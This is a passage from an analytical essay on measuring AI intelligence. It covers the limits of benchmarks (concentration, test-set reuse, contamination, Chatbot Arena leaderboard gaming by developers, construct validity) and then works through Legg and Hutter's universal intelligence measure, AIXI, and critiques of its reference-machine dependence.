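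Careers came to depend on the method too. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) describes how David Aha, then a graduate student, put several datasets online in the late 1980s, and how ranking algorithms on such datasets became the core of applied machine learning for decades. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) quotes Koch and his co-author Peterson, who argue that if a high-status publication requires a record score, "the safest research choice becomes incrementally advancing proven methods, not innovating new ones". A researcher who agreed with McCarthy's review could therefore still have good reason to spend the year on a familiar dataset. *Position* (2026), an essay arguing that ideas should be the unit of value in machine learning, criticizes the field for still often judging work by benchmark numbers.

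### A few datasets from a few institutions

Koch and colleagues measured how concentrated this work had become. They used Papers With Code, a public catalogue that links papers to the datasets they use, to examine dataset use from 2015 to 2020 in 133 tasks, such as face recognition and image generation. For each task they calculated a Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality. It is 0 if researchers use all the datasets for a task equally often and 1 if they all use the same one.

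By 2020 the median task had a coefficient of 0.60. A task with five datasets would have that score if they accounted for 55, 25, 10, 5 and 5 of every 100 uses. After adjusting for the size and age of the tasks, Koch and colleagues estimated that the coefficient had risen by 0.11 in five years, though the rise was weaker in language research. Across the whole catalogue, datasets from twelve institutions accounted for more than half of all uses.

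Researchers also borrowed datasets made for other purposes. For half of the tasks, at least 58% of the papers that used a dataset had borrowed it. Only about 7% of papers on image generation used a dataset built for that task.

Some concentration is healthy, as Koch and colleagues acknowledge. A benchmark is only useful for comparison if many people use it, and few institutions can afford to collect a million labelled photographs or have access to medical records. Their figures predate the boom in large language models, but they show that a large number of papers can test very little variety, since a hundred papers that report progress on the same dataset provide evidence about only one task.

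### What happens to a reused test set

When researchers try many versions of a program on one test set and keep the version with the best score, part of that score may reflect a lucky fit to those particular test items and would disappear on new ones. In the same way, if a hundred people guess their way through a multiple-choice exam, the best of them will get a respectable mark by luck.

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues checked for this by building new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, a smaller collection of pictures in ten classes. They repeated the original procedures as closely as they could. For ImageNet, they took photographs from the same website and a similar period, and gave paid workers the same labelling instructions. They then used the new pictures to test models from about a decade of research.

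Every model did worse, with accuracy falling by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet. The best model on ImageNet dropped from 83% to 72%. In top-five accuracy, which counts an answer as right if the correct label is among the model's five best guesses, the best model's loss equalled about five years of progress.

The drop has three possible components:

old accuracy − new accuracy = adaptivity gap + distribution gap + sampling error.

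The adaptivity gap is the benefit of having tuned models to the old test pictures. The distribution gap arises if the new pictures are systematically harder, and sampling error is chance. Chance could explain only about one point on ImageNet. If tuning explained the rest, the newest models should have lost the most, because they came after the most years of trial and error on the same pictures. They actually lost slightly less. On ImageNet the results lay close to a straight line,

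new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2,

so each point gained on the old test was worth slightly more than a point on the new one. The order of the models hardly changed.

Recht and colleagues concluded that the new pictures were probably a little harder. When they kept only the easiest candidates, the models scored almost exactly as they had originally. So researchers had not merely memorised a test, but 83% is hard to read as a measure of how well a machine sees, because the figure depended heavily on small decisions about which photographs to keep.

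MNIST allowed a cleaner check. Its creators had prepared 60,000 test digits but released only 10,000, and the other 50,000 were lost. In *Cold Case*, Yadav and Bottou (2019) reconstructed them from the original government collection. Their version of LeNet-5 misclassified 0.82% of the familiar test digits and 1.08% of the recovered ones, an error rate about a third higher. But methods that did better on the familiar digits usually did better on the recovered ones too.

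Yadav and Bottou explain why rankings last longer than scores. Two programs that take the same test face the same hard digits, so only the digits on which they disagree matter. Let *a* be the number that only the first program gets wrong and *b* the number that only the second gets wrong. The first is worse, with 95% confidence, if

*a* − *b* ≥ 1.7 × √(*a* + *b*).

Suppose the first program makes 200 errors in 10,000 and the second makes 170, with *a* = 40 and *b* = 10. The difference is 30, well above the threshold of 12. Researchers could make more than 4,500 such comparisons on the same digits, tightening the threshold to match, and still trust this result. But after just 50 experiments, the first program's own error rate would be uncertain by half a percentage point either way, too much to distinguish 2% from 1.7%.

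Reuse therefore did much less damage than many researchers had feared, at least for programs that recognise images, and the field really was getting better at the tasks it measured.

### Contamination and saturation

Language models bring a different problem, *contamination*, which is the presence of test items, or close copies of them, in a system's training data. For example, the questions of the AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, are on the web with worked solutions. A model trained on those pages could answer an old question correctly by recalling the solution. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) found that 38% of the 445 language-model benchmarks it reviewed reused data from earlier benchmarks or human exams, which makes contamination more likely.

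The reassuring results on image classifiers do not apply to contaminated tests, because those programs had not trained on the answers, even though the researchers had seen their test scores. Contamination can change the models' ranking as well as their scores, as Chen warned about IQ tests.

*Saturation* is the point at which top scores are so high that a benchmark no longer separates systems. On MNIST, for example, the best systems of 2012 misclassified only 23 test digits. Saturation can come quickly. Researchers introduced SuperGLUE, a suite of English-language tasks, in 2019. By January 2021, Microsoft had announced that its DeBERTa model surpassed human performance on it, and called this a milestone toward general AI.

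*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks and excluded a benchmark as saturated if the normalised gap between the best model and the median one was below 0.05. Only four were excluded. That probably understates the problem for developers of the strongest systems, because the 53 models included some very small ones, and a benchmark can separate the best model from the median one but still be useless for choosing between the best three. The count also doesn't measure how fast benchmarks saturate.

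### Gaming a leaderboard

One way to avoid both problems is to keep changing the questions. On Chatbot Arena, a website that opened in 2023, anyone can type a request, compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into scores using the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that model A beats model B depends only on the difference between their scores. On the Arena's scale, a lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the time, and a lead of 17 points about 52%.

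The requests vary widely, but the leaderboard ranks models by one number, and companies wanted to be at the top. Singh, Nan and colleagues found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) that some developers had tested many versions of a model privately and could then publish only the best. Meta had 27 private versions on the site in the run-up to its Llama 4 release. Even if all the versions were equally good, their scores would differ by chance, so the highest score would on average be above that of a single entry.

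To demonstrate this, Singh and colleagues secretly entered two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models ranked between them.

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputed much of this. It pointed out that the error margins of the identical copies overlapped, so the difference was ordinary noise. That is true but does not answer the objection, because a developer who can pick the best of many entries benefits from ordinary noise. LMArena's better reply was that the gains Singh and colleagues had simulated, roughly 100 points from ten private versions (elsewhere they give about 50 points from twenty), depended on an arbitrary assumption about how much the versions varied. Its own estimate was about 11 points after 50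 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as new votes arrived, so luck alone probably gives a developer little lasting advantage.

LMArena adds that any larger gain must come from a better model. But a model can become better at winning votes without becoming better at much else. In April 2025 LMArena itself said that Meta should have made clear that its Llama 4 entry was a version customised for human preference (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025).

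Singh and colleagues also trained models on different amounts of Arena data. Raising its share of the training data from zero to 70% increased the win rate on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 prompts, from 23.5% to 49.9%, but helped little on other tasks. LMArena replied that a language model judges ArenaHard, so the result does not show what would happen with human voters. Singh and colleagues say ArenaHard's rankings correlate at 98.6% with Arena's, which makes a similar effect with human voters plausible, though perhaps smaller.

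Most of the critics worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the Arena, and they disclosed this. LMArena, which was defending its own product, said that any developer could test privately and that its policy had been public since March 2024. But it also promised that when a developer had tested more than ten versions at once, it would mark the scores as provisional until 2,000 new votes came in.

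Popularity with voters is also a narrow measure, no matter how varied their requests are. *On the Measure of a Model* (Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard, 2025) compared Arena scores with scores on ARC, a set of puzzles that Chollet designed to test intelligence, and found that the model that did better on one did not always do better on the other.

### Whether a score means what its name says

*Construct validity* is the degree to which a test measures what it is named after. The AIME is a fair test of school mathematics for people who take it without a calculator, so its problems use numbers that are easy to work with. Bean and colleagues point out that a model's success on it therefore would not predict how well the model handles large numbers. A benchmark that used the same questions to measure mathematical ability in general would have poor construct validity, even with no contamination and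 an honest leaderboard.

Bean and 28 other reviewers looked for such problems in 445 benchmarks from leading conferences. About 78% of the benchmarks came with a definition of what was being measured, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 53% came with evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to, and 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare models. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. The percentages are approximate, because two reviewers reading the same paper agreed only moderately. Still, the gap between what benchmark makers claim to measure and what they check is too large to be explained by reviewer disagreement.

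Desai and colleagues tested the validity of benchmarks by comparing how they rank models. If "reasoning" and "knowledge" are different abilities, two reasoning benchmarks should rank models more alike than a reasoning benchmark and a knowledge benchmark do, but often they did not. In one analysis, sharing a format, such as multiple choice, predicted similar rankings about twice as strongly as sharing a supposed ability.

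They also examined BBQ, a benchmark of social bias. One item says that Maria and John often go to the gym together, then asks who is strong. The correct answer is that the text doesn't give enough information to tell. A model might choose John because it is biased or because it reasons badly, and BBQ's accuracy scores correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other tests of bias.

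This overlap partly supports the defenders of narrow tests. If capability benchmarks mostly rank language models in the same order, a model's rank on one may predict its rank on the others fairly well. Desai and colleagues did not isolate a general level of ability that could explain all the scores. But a benchmark that predicts results on the others indicates general ability only if the benchmarks together represent it.

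Raji and colleagues deny that benchmarks such as ImageNet and GLUE can measure general ability. Their paper's title comes from a children's book in which *Sesame Street*'s Grover visits a museum that is supposed to hold everything in the whole wide world. The rooms are arbitrary, one of them contains only carrots, and a door marked "Everything Else" leads outside. They compare this museum to ImageNet, which one of its creators called an attempt to map the entire world of objects. ImageNet's categories came from twelve branches of an English dictionary-like database, and 45% of its pictures came from the United States and 1% from China. GLUE, the predecessor of SuperGLUE, started from about 30 proposals that its creators requested from colleagues, some of which were dropped for reasons such as licensing. The final set had nine tasks, all in English and all about single sentences or pairs of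 texts.

Raji and colleagues conclude that no finite dataset can represent general ability, and that making the dataset larger would not help. They would keep benchmarks for specific practical tasks and study broader abilities in other ways, such as analysing a system's errors.

A finite set of tasks could still be a good test of general intelligence if the tasks were chosen at random. A pollster can learn a lot about millions of voters from a thousand of them, because the pollster knows who the voters are and can choose among them at random. Nobody has a list of all the tasks that call for intelligence, so GLUE's tasks could not be a random sample of them. Masum and his colleagues had run into the same difficulty in 2002, when they could not say which tasks a broad test should use.

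## Intelligence as success across all computable environments

Legg and Hutter avoided choosing tasks by including all of them. Their measure, *universal intelligence*, covers every environment that a computer could simulate, given enough time and memory. An environment can involve chance, as long as a computer could work out the probabilities. A fixed rule weights each environment, so nobody has to judge its importance, and an agent's score is the weighted sum of its performance in all of them.

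### Agent, environment and reward

The environment repeatedly sends the agent an observation and a reward, and the agent responds in turn with an action. In Legg and Hutter's example, someone tosses two 50-cent coins and the player guesses how many heads will come up. The guess is the action, the way the coins land is the observation, and the reward is both coins for a correct guess and nothing otherwise. With fair coins, one head is the most likely result, so the best strategy is to guess one every time. If the coins are heavily biased, a good player will notice after a while and change the guess.

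A *policy*, written π, is an agent's rule for choosing actions. It gives the probability of each next action for every possible history of the game. The environment, written μ, is a similar rule that gives the probability of each next observation and reward. Legg and Hutter place no limits on how the agent works internally, so π could describe a program or a person pressing buttons.

The reward alone determines the goal in each environment. The agent always tries to collect as much reward as possible, but the environment can give that reward for winning at chess, solving a puzzle or anything else.

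Adding up the rewards raises a question about time. Suppose one agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 every turn, while another spends 80 turns exploring, earns 0.2 a turn on average, and then earns 1.0 every turn. After 100 turns the first leads by 90 to 36, but after 640 turns the second overtakes it. The usual way to compare them is to discount later rewards. If each reward counts 5% less than the one before, however, an agent has little reason to plan more than about 20 turns ahead, and some tasks need longer plans than that. Legg and Hutter instead admit only environments whose rewards can never add up to more than 1. The environment itself then settles how much early and late success are worth. The agent's performance is

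V(π, μ) = expected value of (r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + …) ≤ 1,

where r₁ is the reward on the first turn, r₂ the reward on the second, and so on. V is the total that policy π would collect on average if it played in environment μ many times.

### Why simple environments weigh more

There are infinitely many computable environments, so they cannot all have the same weight. If they did, an agent that scored 0.5 in every environment and an agent that scored 0.6 would both have an infinite total. Legg and Hutter keep the total finite by giving less weight to more complex environments.

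They measure an environment's complexity by its *Kolmogorov complexity*, K(μ), which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment to a chosen computer, the *reference machine*. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a very short program can print it. A long string of random coin flips almost always has high complexity because no program much shorter than the string can print it. The weight of an environment is 2^(−K(μ)), so each additional bit of complexity halves the weight.

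These weights never add up to more than 1. On the kind of reference machine that Legg and Hutter use, no complete program is the beginning of another. Imagine someone who tosses a coin for each bit until the bits spell out a complete program. The chance of getting one particular program of *n* bits is 2^(−*n*), and the chances of all the different results cannot exceed 1 in total. The complete definition is

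Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ),

where the sum runs over all computable environments with a total reward of at most 1. The score Υ (the Greek letter upsilon) therefore lies between 0 and 1.

Other shrinking weights would also keep the sum finite. Legg and Hutter chose these because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence. When an IQ test asks what follows 2, 4, 6, 8, the answer is 10. But the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 for k = 1 to 4, and then gives 58. People who answer 10 are using Occam's razor. If simple environments get more weight, agents that use Occam's razor will do better on average.

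More intelligent agents will not do better every time. In another of Legg and Hutter's examples, a questioner points to twenty $10 notes one by one and asks "Yes or No?". Answering "yes" wins the note, but a player who says "yes" to the thirteenth gets shot. Someone not intelligent enough to notice the pattern might say "no" and survive. Legg and Hutter still consider "yes" the intelligent answer, given what the player knew, which is why they judge agents by an average over many environments.

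*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the link between intelligence and good decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. That appeal is one of the weaker steps. Legg and Hutter support it mainly by saying that people generally consider the razor rational and that IQ tests reward it. These are reasons to think the razor is part of the ordinary idea of intelligence, but they don't establish that an agent is more likely to meet simple environments.

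Complexity is also different from difficulty. An extremely complex environment is easy if it gives the full reward whatever the agent does. Conversely, the rules of Go are short, but few people play it well.

### An example with four environments

Suppose there are only four environments, with complexities of 2, 3, 4 and 8 bits. A specialist masters the 8-bit one and fails at the others. A generalist does moderately well at the three simpler ones and badly at the 8-bit one.

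| Environment | K | Weight | Specialist's V | Generalist's V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1/4 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B | 3 | 1/8 | 0 | 0.5 |
| C | 4 | 1/16 | 0 | 0.5 |
| D | 8 | 1/256 | 1 | 0.1 |
| **Υ** | | | **0.004** | **0.219** |

The specialist scores 1 × 1/256, or about 0.004. The generalist scores 0.125 + 0.0625 + 0.03125 + 0.0004, or about 0.219, 56 times as much. A plain average would also have favoured the generalist, but only by 0.4 to 0.25.

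Most of the gap therefore comes from the weights, not from breadth. Complete mastery of D adds no more to the total than an improvement of 0.016 in A. A specialist that had mastered only A would have scored 0.25 and beaten the generalist. With infinitely many environments, a single one will usually contribute much less to the total, but the formula still does not reward breadth itself. It rewards success in simple environments, and an agent normally needs to be flexible to succeed in many of them.

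*Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) objects that an agent's score depends almost completely on environments with a complexity of 100 bits or less, although almost all environments are more complex. The 100-bit cutoff is only rough, because environments above it are so numerous that their tiny weights add up. But the weights sum to at most 1, so some finite set of environments must account for nearly all of any agent's score.

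### Ranking agents from random to learning

Legg and Hutter compared several simple agents to see whether the formula ranks them sensibly. An agent that acts at random cannot exploit even obvious patterns, so they put it lowest among agents that are not trying to do badly. They also gave Deep Blue a very low score. It does extremely well at chess, but chess has a small weight, and Deep Blue does poorly elsewhere.

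They placed a very basic learner above both. It keeps a table of what it observed, what it did and what reward followed. Nine times out of ten it takes the action that has brought the most reward after the current observation, and otherwise it acts at random. It would lose to Deep Blue at chess every time, but it can learn simple regularities in almost any environment.

Two small environments distinguish this learner from better ones. The first gives a reward whenever the agent's action differs from its previous one, so the best strategy is to alternate. The basic learner cannot learn this because its table doesn't record the previous action, but an agent whose table goes back two turns can. The second environment is a playground slide. Resting at the bottom gives a small reward each turn, while climbing gives none but lets the agent slide down on the next turn for a much larger reward. Over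 two turns, climbing and sliding yields more than five times as much reward as resting. An agent that considers only the next reward will rest, but one that adds up its next two expected rewards will climb.

This order is reasonable and agrees with the earlier argument that a narrow skill is poor evidence of general ability, but it rests on informal arguments. Legg and Hutter did not calculate any of the scores, and they admit that with more complex agents it is usually hard to establish which ranks higher. They could not determine where humans would rank. People should do well in very simple environments, but much of the brain processes information from human senses, and they thought some learning algorithms might do nearly as well.

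### AIXI, the agent with the highest score

At the top of the ranking is AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter introduced in 2000. It chooses its actions as follows:

1. It starts with every computable environment as a hypothesis about where it is, and gives each one the weight 2^(−K(μ)).
2. After each observation and reward, it multiplies every hypothesis's weight by the probability which that hypothesis gave to what happened. Hypotheses that predicted badly lose influence.
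3. It considers every action and every future that might follow, assuming that it will go on choosing well, and takes the action with the highest expected total reward.

Suppose AIXI is playing the coin game and considers only two hypotheses, that the coins are fair and that both always land heads. If the second takes two more bits to describe, it starts with a quarter of the weight of the first. Fair coins give two heads a quarter of the time and the trick coins always do, so after one toss of two heads the hypotheses are equally likely. Guessing two heads on the next toss is now worth 62.5 cents on average and guessing one head is worth 25, so AIXI guesses two.

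AIXI needs no separate instruction to explore. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) explains that AIXI tries something unfamiliar when it expects the information to bring more reward later, and stops when it is sure enough.

No agent can score higher than AIXI, which *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) defines as the best policy in a single "mixture" of all the environments. The mixture is like a lottery that picks an environment with probability proportional to its weight, without the agent being told which one. The higher an agent's average reward in this lottery, the higher its Υ, so the best policy in the mixture also has the highest Υ. AIXI's top rank is therefore not independent evidence for the measure, since Legg and Hutter derived Υ from an earlier ordering of agents that Hutter had built around AIXI.

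AIXI performs best on average, but not in every environment. For example, it would be shot in the game with the $10 notes if it had no warning. Legg and Hutter also cited a proof that AIXI eventually performs optimally wherever a general agent could. That guarantee is weaker than it sounds. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) reports that some choices of the initial weights prevent AIXI from ever learning to act optimally, and that a built-in tendency to explore can help.

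Nobody can build AIXI, because no program can compute Kolmogorov complexity. Finding the shortest program that produces a given output requires knowing which shorter programs will eventually produce it and which will run forever, and no general method can determine this. For the same reason, nobody can calculate Υ exactly, although researchers have built approximations to both AIXI and Υ.

### What the definition offers

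The formula does not mention people, and an agent's Υ, unlike an IQ, does not depend on whether other agents exist. The measure is also graded, so a slightly better learning algorithm gets a slightly higher score. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) contrasts this with Turing's test, which an agent either passes or fails. The measure applies to anything that can receive observations and choose actions. Chen counts definitions of this kind among the closest to a consensus on intelligence in humans and machines.

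Genewein and colleagues, who include both Legg and Hutter, describe human-level AI and superintelligence as points on a continuum of Υ, but say that their use of the score is "not literal". In practice, they define human-level AI by human performance, as roughly the median on most cognitive tasks. They could hardly have used Υ for this, since nobody knows a human's Υ.

What counts as the agent can also be unclear. Genewein and colleagues point out that AIXI starts without experience, so comparing it with a language model that has already trained on a vast amount of text would be unfair. The proper comparison is with the model's design and training method, or else AIXI should get the same text first. A company that asked for the Υ of its latest model would have to say whether it meant the trained model or the design and training method.

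### A capable agent that ignores the reward

An agent may be able to do well but have no interest in doing so. In the example with four environments, an agent that could have matched the generalist but did not care about the reward might score 0, below the specialist.

Legg and Hutter considered an agent with no desire to use its intelligence, and replied that this intelligence would be unobservable and "of no practical consequence". Their reply is fair if the agent does nothing at all, but it fails if the agent wants something other than the reward, because the agent may then pursue that goal very effectively, with observable consequences.

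The clearest case is in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015), which describes a twin of AIXI that tries to get as little reward as possible. The twin has the lowest score of any agent, yet avoiding reward is exactly as hard as collecting it, since reversing the rewards would turn the twin into a reward-seeker. The paper adds that a random agent would score 1/2 with suitably symmetric weights. A tester could then recognise the twin as capable, because its score would be much too low to be an accident, but could not recognise a capable agent that pursues goals unrelated to reward.

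In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Ned Block, a critic of Turing's game, distinguishes the disposition to act intelligently from the capacity to do so. A machine that believes it is better off acting stupidly lacks the disposition but keeps the capacity. Υ measures the disposition, what the agent actually does when a reward is on offer, whereas most people use "intelligence" to mean the capacity.

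A fixed reward underrates agents that don't want it. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) shows that AIXI can pursue many goals other than a sum of rewards, and that the environment then need not send rewards at all. But to measure each agent by its own goals, a tester would first have to find out what they are, and guessing them from behaviour is risky. A fixed reward avoids this problem, whereas a tester who guesses could rate a stone as perfectly successful by assuming its goal is to lie still.

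### Unlimited computing time

The formula does not account for how long an agent thinks. Two agents that choose the same actions get the same score, even if one needs a second for each move and the other a billion years. Several earlier definitions of intelligence did account for time. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, for example, defined intelligence as the ability to optimally use limited resources, including time, to achieve goals.

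Legg and Hutter called limits on computing resources "either superfluous, or wrong" as part of a definition of intelligence. If such limits are an unavoidable part of reality, every real agent is already subject to them, so the definition need not mention them. If someone discovered a vastly more powerful kind of computer, it would be odd to deny that the resulting machines were intelligent. They also argued that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, nobody would call the rat more intelligent just because its brain was smaller.

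The rat is a good argument against dividing intelligence by brain size, but it doesn't show that a measure can ignore time. A learner driver who needs an hour to decide whether to brake will rightly fail the test, because traffic keeps moving in the meantime. In Legg and Hutter's formula, agent and environment take turns, so nothing changes while the agent computes, and no environment in the sum can penalise slowness. They say that taking turns is not a serious restriction, but it is here. A separate limit on computing would be superfluous only if computing limits already affected the score, and under this formula they do not.

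Their better point is that efficiency matters and deserves its own measure. *Watts-Per-Intelligence* (2025) takes this approach by replacing the infinite sum with a weighted score on a finite list of tasks and relating that score to the energy a system uses. Υ does reward one kind of efficiency, because an agent that learns in fewer turns has more turns left to collect rewards. Chollet later raised another kind when he objected that a measure of performance doesn't account for how much knowledge was built into the agent beforehand.

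### A huge lookup table

Block's objection to Turing's game, based on a machine that looks up its replies, also applies to Υ. The machine's programmers list every sensible conversation that two people could type in an hour. The list is enormous but finite. When the interrogator types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second sentence. After the interrogator's next sentence, the machine keeps only the conversations that begin with the three sentences typed so far, and types the fourth sentence of one of them.

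Block concludes that the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers thought of everything it says. He compares it to a man who plays two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. The brilliant games that result are no evidence that the man is brilliant. But Block thinks a machine that could learn and solve problems for itself would have its own intelligence, even though somebody had built it.

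Legg and Hutter reply that they "simply do not care" whether an agent uses a clever algorithm or a gigantic table, as long as it succeeds in a wide range of environments. This concedes a lot, because in Leike and Hutter's later version of the measure, which discounts future rewards, a table that stores AIXI's first *k* actions can score arbitrarily close to AIXI if *k* is large enough. After those *k* actions, the machine can repeat one action forever, because the remaining rewards have almost no weight.

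*Behaviorism and psychologism* disputes Block's account, arguing that the machine's linguistic behaviour, rather than its internal processing, reveals its lack of intelligence. That argument would defend behavioural tests in general, but it does little to defend Υ, which measures only the reward that behaviour earns.

Block seems right that the table does not think, and Υ does not reflect this. But the objection only slightly weakens Υ as a measure of what a machine can do. If a machine can receive any of ten perceptions each turn, a table for 100 turns needs about 10^100 entries, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, and someone would have to work out AIXI's moves to fill it in. Real machines can hold only small pieces of such a table, as a language model does when its training data include the answers to a benchmark. A few thousand memorised answers could invalidate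 a fixed benchmark, but they would cover almost none of the environments in Legg and Hutter's sum. They would raise Υ noticeably only if they happened to cover some of the very simplest environments.

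## Choosing and weighting the environments

How simple an environment is depends on the reference machine, the computer on which Legg and Hutter count the length of a program. A rule that takes one instruction in one programming language may take a page in another. Mathematicians can often ignore this difference because of the *invariance theorem*. One universal machine can imitate another if it first reads a translation program, so changing machines lengthens a shortest program by at most the length of the translator. Hibbard (2008) notes in *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence* that Legg and Hutter cited the theorem as a reason simply to pick a machine, though they warned that the choice could affect how agents compare.

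The theorem does little to limit changes in Υ, because each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight. A translator of only ten bits can change a weight by a factor of 1,024, and most real translators are much longer.

### Reversing a ranking

In the example with four environments, the generalist scored 0.219 and the specialist 0.004. Suppose a tester switches to a new reference machine. When this machine reads the program "1", it runs environment D. When it reads two zeros, it runs whatever follows as a program for the old machine. It can therefore still run everything the old machine could, but each of those programs is two bits longer.

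| Environment | Old K | New K | New weight | Specialist's V | Generalist's V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 4 | 1/16 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B | 3 | 5 | 1/32 | 0 | 0.5 |
| C | 4 | 6 | 1/64 | 0 | 0.5 |
| D | 8 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 0.1 |
| **New Υ** | | | | **0.500** | **0.105** |

The specialist now wins by almost five to one, although neither agent has changed.

Hibbard proved that a tester can do this for any environment. If the machine requires eleven zeros instead of two, all the other environments have a combined weight of less than 0.001. Every agent's score is then almost exactly half its performance in the favoured environment. If that environment is chess against ordinary opponents, Deep Blue scores nearly 0.5, and no agent can score much higher.

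Leike and Hutter showed that even AIXI can score close to the minimum Υ. AIXI has the highest Υ only if the tester uses the same reference machine as AIXI. Suppose AIXI's first action is always "left". A tester can add an environment that never gives any reward if the first action is "left" and otherwise gives the full reward forever, and choose a reference machine that gives this environment a weight of 0.999. AIXI then scores at most 0.001, while any agent that begins with a different action scores at least 0.999.

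The opposite trick can bring any computable policy close to the top, even doing nothing. In that case, the tester gives most of the weight to an environment that behaves like the usual mixture of environments as long as the agent does nothing, but gives zero reward forever once it acts. Leike and Hutter call these weights a *dogmatic prior*. If AIXI starts with them, it also does nothing, unless it expects almost no reward from doing nothing. It never discovers that acting would not end its rewards, because it would have to act to find out.

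Ranking agents across environments requires weighting the environments, and the agents themselves cannot supply the weights. Without weights, one agent could be called better than another only if it did at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. No agent ever meets this standard against another. If two agents act differently in some situation, there is an environment that leads to that situation, then rewards the first agent's choice forever and punishes the second's, and another environment that does the reverse.

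### No free lunch

A tester cannot give equal weight to infinitely many environments. Equal weights are possible for a large finite set, but they cannot distinguish between methods if the set contains every problem of a given finite kind, because all methods then have the same average performance. David Wolpert and William Macready proved this result, the *no-free-lunch theorem*, for optimisation in 1997.

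Suppose a machine shows a learner three bits, each 0 or 1, and the learner must guess the fourth. The sixteen possible four-bit sequences all have the same weight. Two of them, 1110 and 1111, begin with 111. A learner that expects the pattern to continue is right on one and wrong on the other, and so is a learner that expects a change. The same is true after every other beginning, so every learner gets half the answers right.

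Hibbard proved a version of the no-free-lunch theorem for agents that collect rewards. His environments have a finite number of states and never return to a state they have left, and environments with the same number of states get equal weight. Every agent then scores exactly the average of the possible rewards, because each environment that gives a high reward for an action in some state has a counterpart that gives a low reward for it and is otherwise identical. The agent behaves the same way in both until it takes that action, and it can never return to that state to use what it has learned. Hibbard points out that the no-return condition is less artificial than it seems, since the second law of thermodynamics keeps the physical universe from repeating a state exactly.

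With equal weights, the past gives no information about the future, so agents have nothing to learn. The theorem does not make general intelligence impossible, but Hibbard concludes that a useful measure must favour environments in which agents can predict the future from the past. Weighting by program length usually does this, because short programs tend to produce regular behaviour. The theorem does not determine which regularities should count most, and Hibbard's other result shows how much the measure depends on that choice.

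### The search for a natural machine

A defender of Υ can reply that these reference machines are contrived. Nobody would choose a machine whose shortest program punishes the agent for moving, and the machines people would choose may all give similar weights. But it is hard to say what makes a machine natural without just listing the ones people like.

*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) considers requiring a short translator between the chosen machine and a standard one, but someone still has to choose the standard machine. The requirement may also be too weak to exclude dogmatic machines, which make AIXI follow a favoured policy unless the reward it expects from doing so falls below a set threshold. Leike and Hutter estimate that, with a threshold of a thousandth of the maximum reward, about ten extra bits are enough to run ordinary programs on such a machine. Translating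 the other way takes little more than a description of the ordinary machine and the favoured policy, and the policy can be as short as "do nothing".

Markus Müller tried to avoid choosing a standard machine. He considered a random walk among universal machines that moves more often to machines the current one can imitate with a short program. If the walk eventually spent a fixed share of its time on each machine, those shares could indicate how natural the machines are. Müller found in 2010 that no such shares exist.

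Experience could make the choice of reference machine matter less. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) argues that the choice matters only for short sequences of data, and that giving a predictor a large body of existing knowledge at the start makes its sequence long. This is a good defence for prediction, because a weather forecaster sees tomorrow's weather whatever the forecast was. It is weaker for agents, which see only the results of the actions they take, so AIXI can keep a dogmatic belief forever without testing it.

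In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Joel Veness say that very powerful agents such as AIXI would score well on any reference machine if they could train on samples before the test. For example, a single reward after a forbidden action would rule out the dogmatic environment described above. But Legg and Veness accept that the choice of reference machine still matters for more limited agents, including every agent anyone can build. Experiments can partly settle whether it matters enough to spoil a test.

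### Weights based on the world

A tester can choose a machine that suits the purpose instead of looking for a neutral one. According to Legg and Veness, a machine based on the programming language Lisp would give more weight to environments that are easy to describe with lists, and one based on Prolog would favour environments with logical rules. They suggest that a much more complex machine could have three-dimensional space and elementary physics built in. At the extreme, the test would become a simulation of the real world, with each challenge as likely as it is in life, but such a machine would be far harder to build.

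Hibbard makes the simpler proposal of writing the environments in an ordinary programming language with numerical operations. People describe the physical world largely in numbers, and an agent can more easily recognise that a new situation resembles an old one if both are numerical. He would also set a minimum and a maximum program length. The minimum would stop a few tiny environments from dominating the score. The maximum would make the set of environments finite, which would allow complex environments to be weighted more heavily than simple ones. Hibbard thinks that may be right, because Occam's razor favours short answers, whereas the programs in a test are questions, and longer ones are arguably harder.

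Realistic weights would make a score more useful to someone who wants to use the machine, but they would favor common situations, and most of what a person does in a day, such as opening doors, requires little intelligence. The weights would also have to be based on a particular setting, and a deep-sea robot faces different problems from a program that trades shares. A measure with realistic weights would therefore lose Υ's independence from human circumstances, which was part of its appeal.

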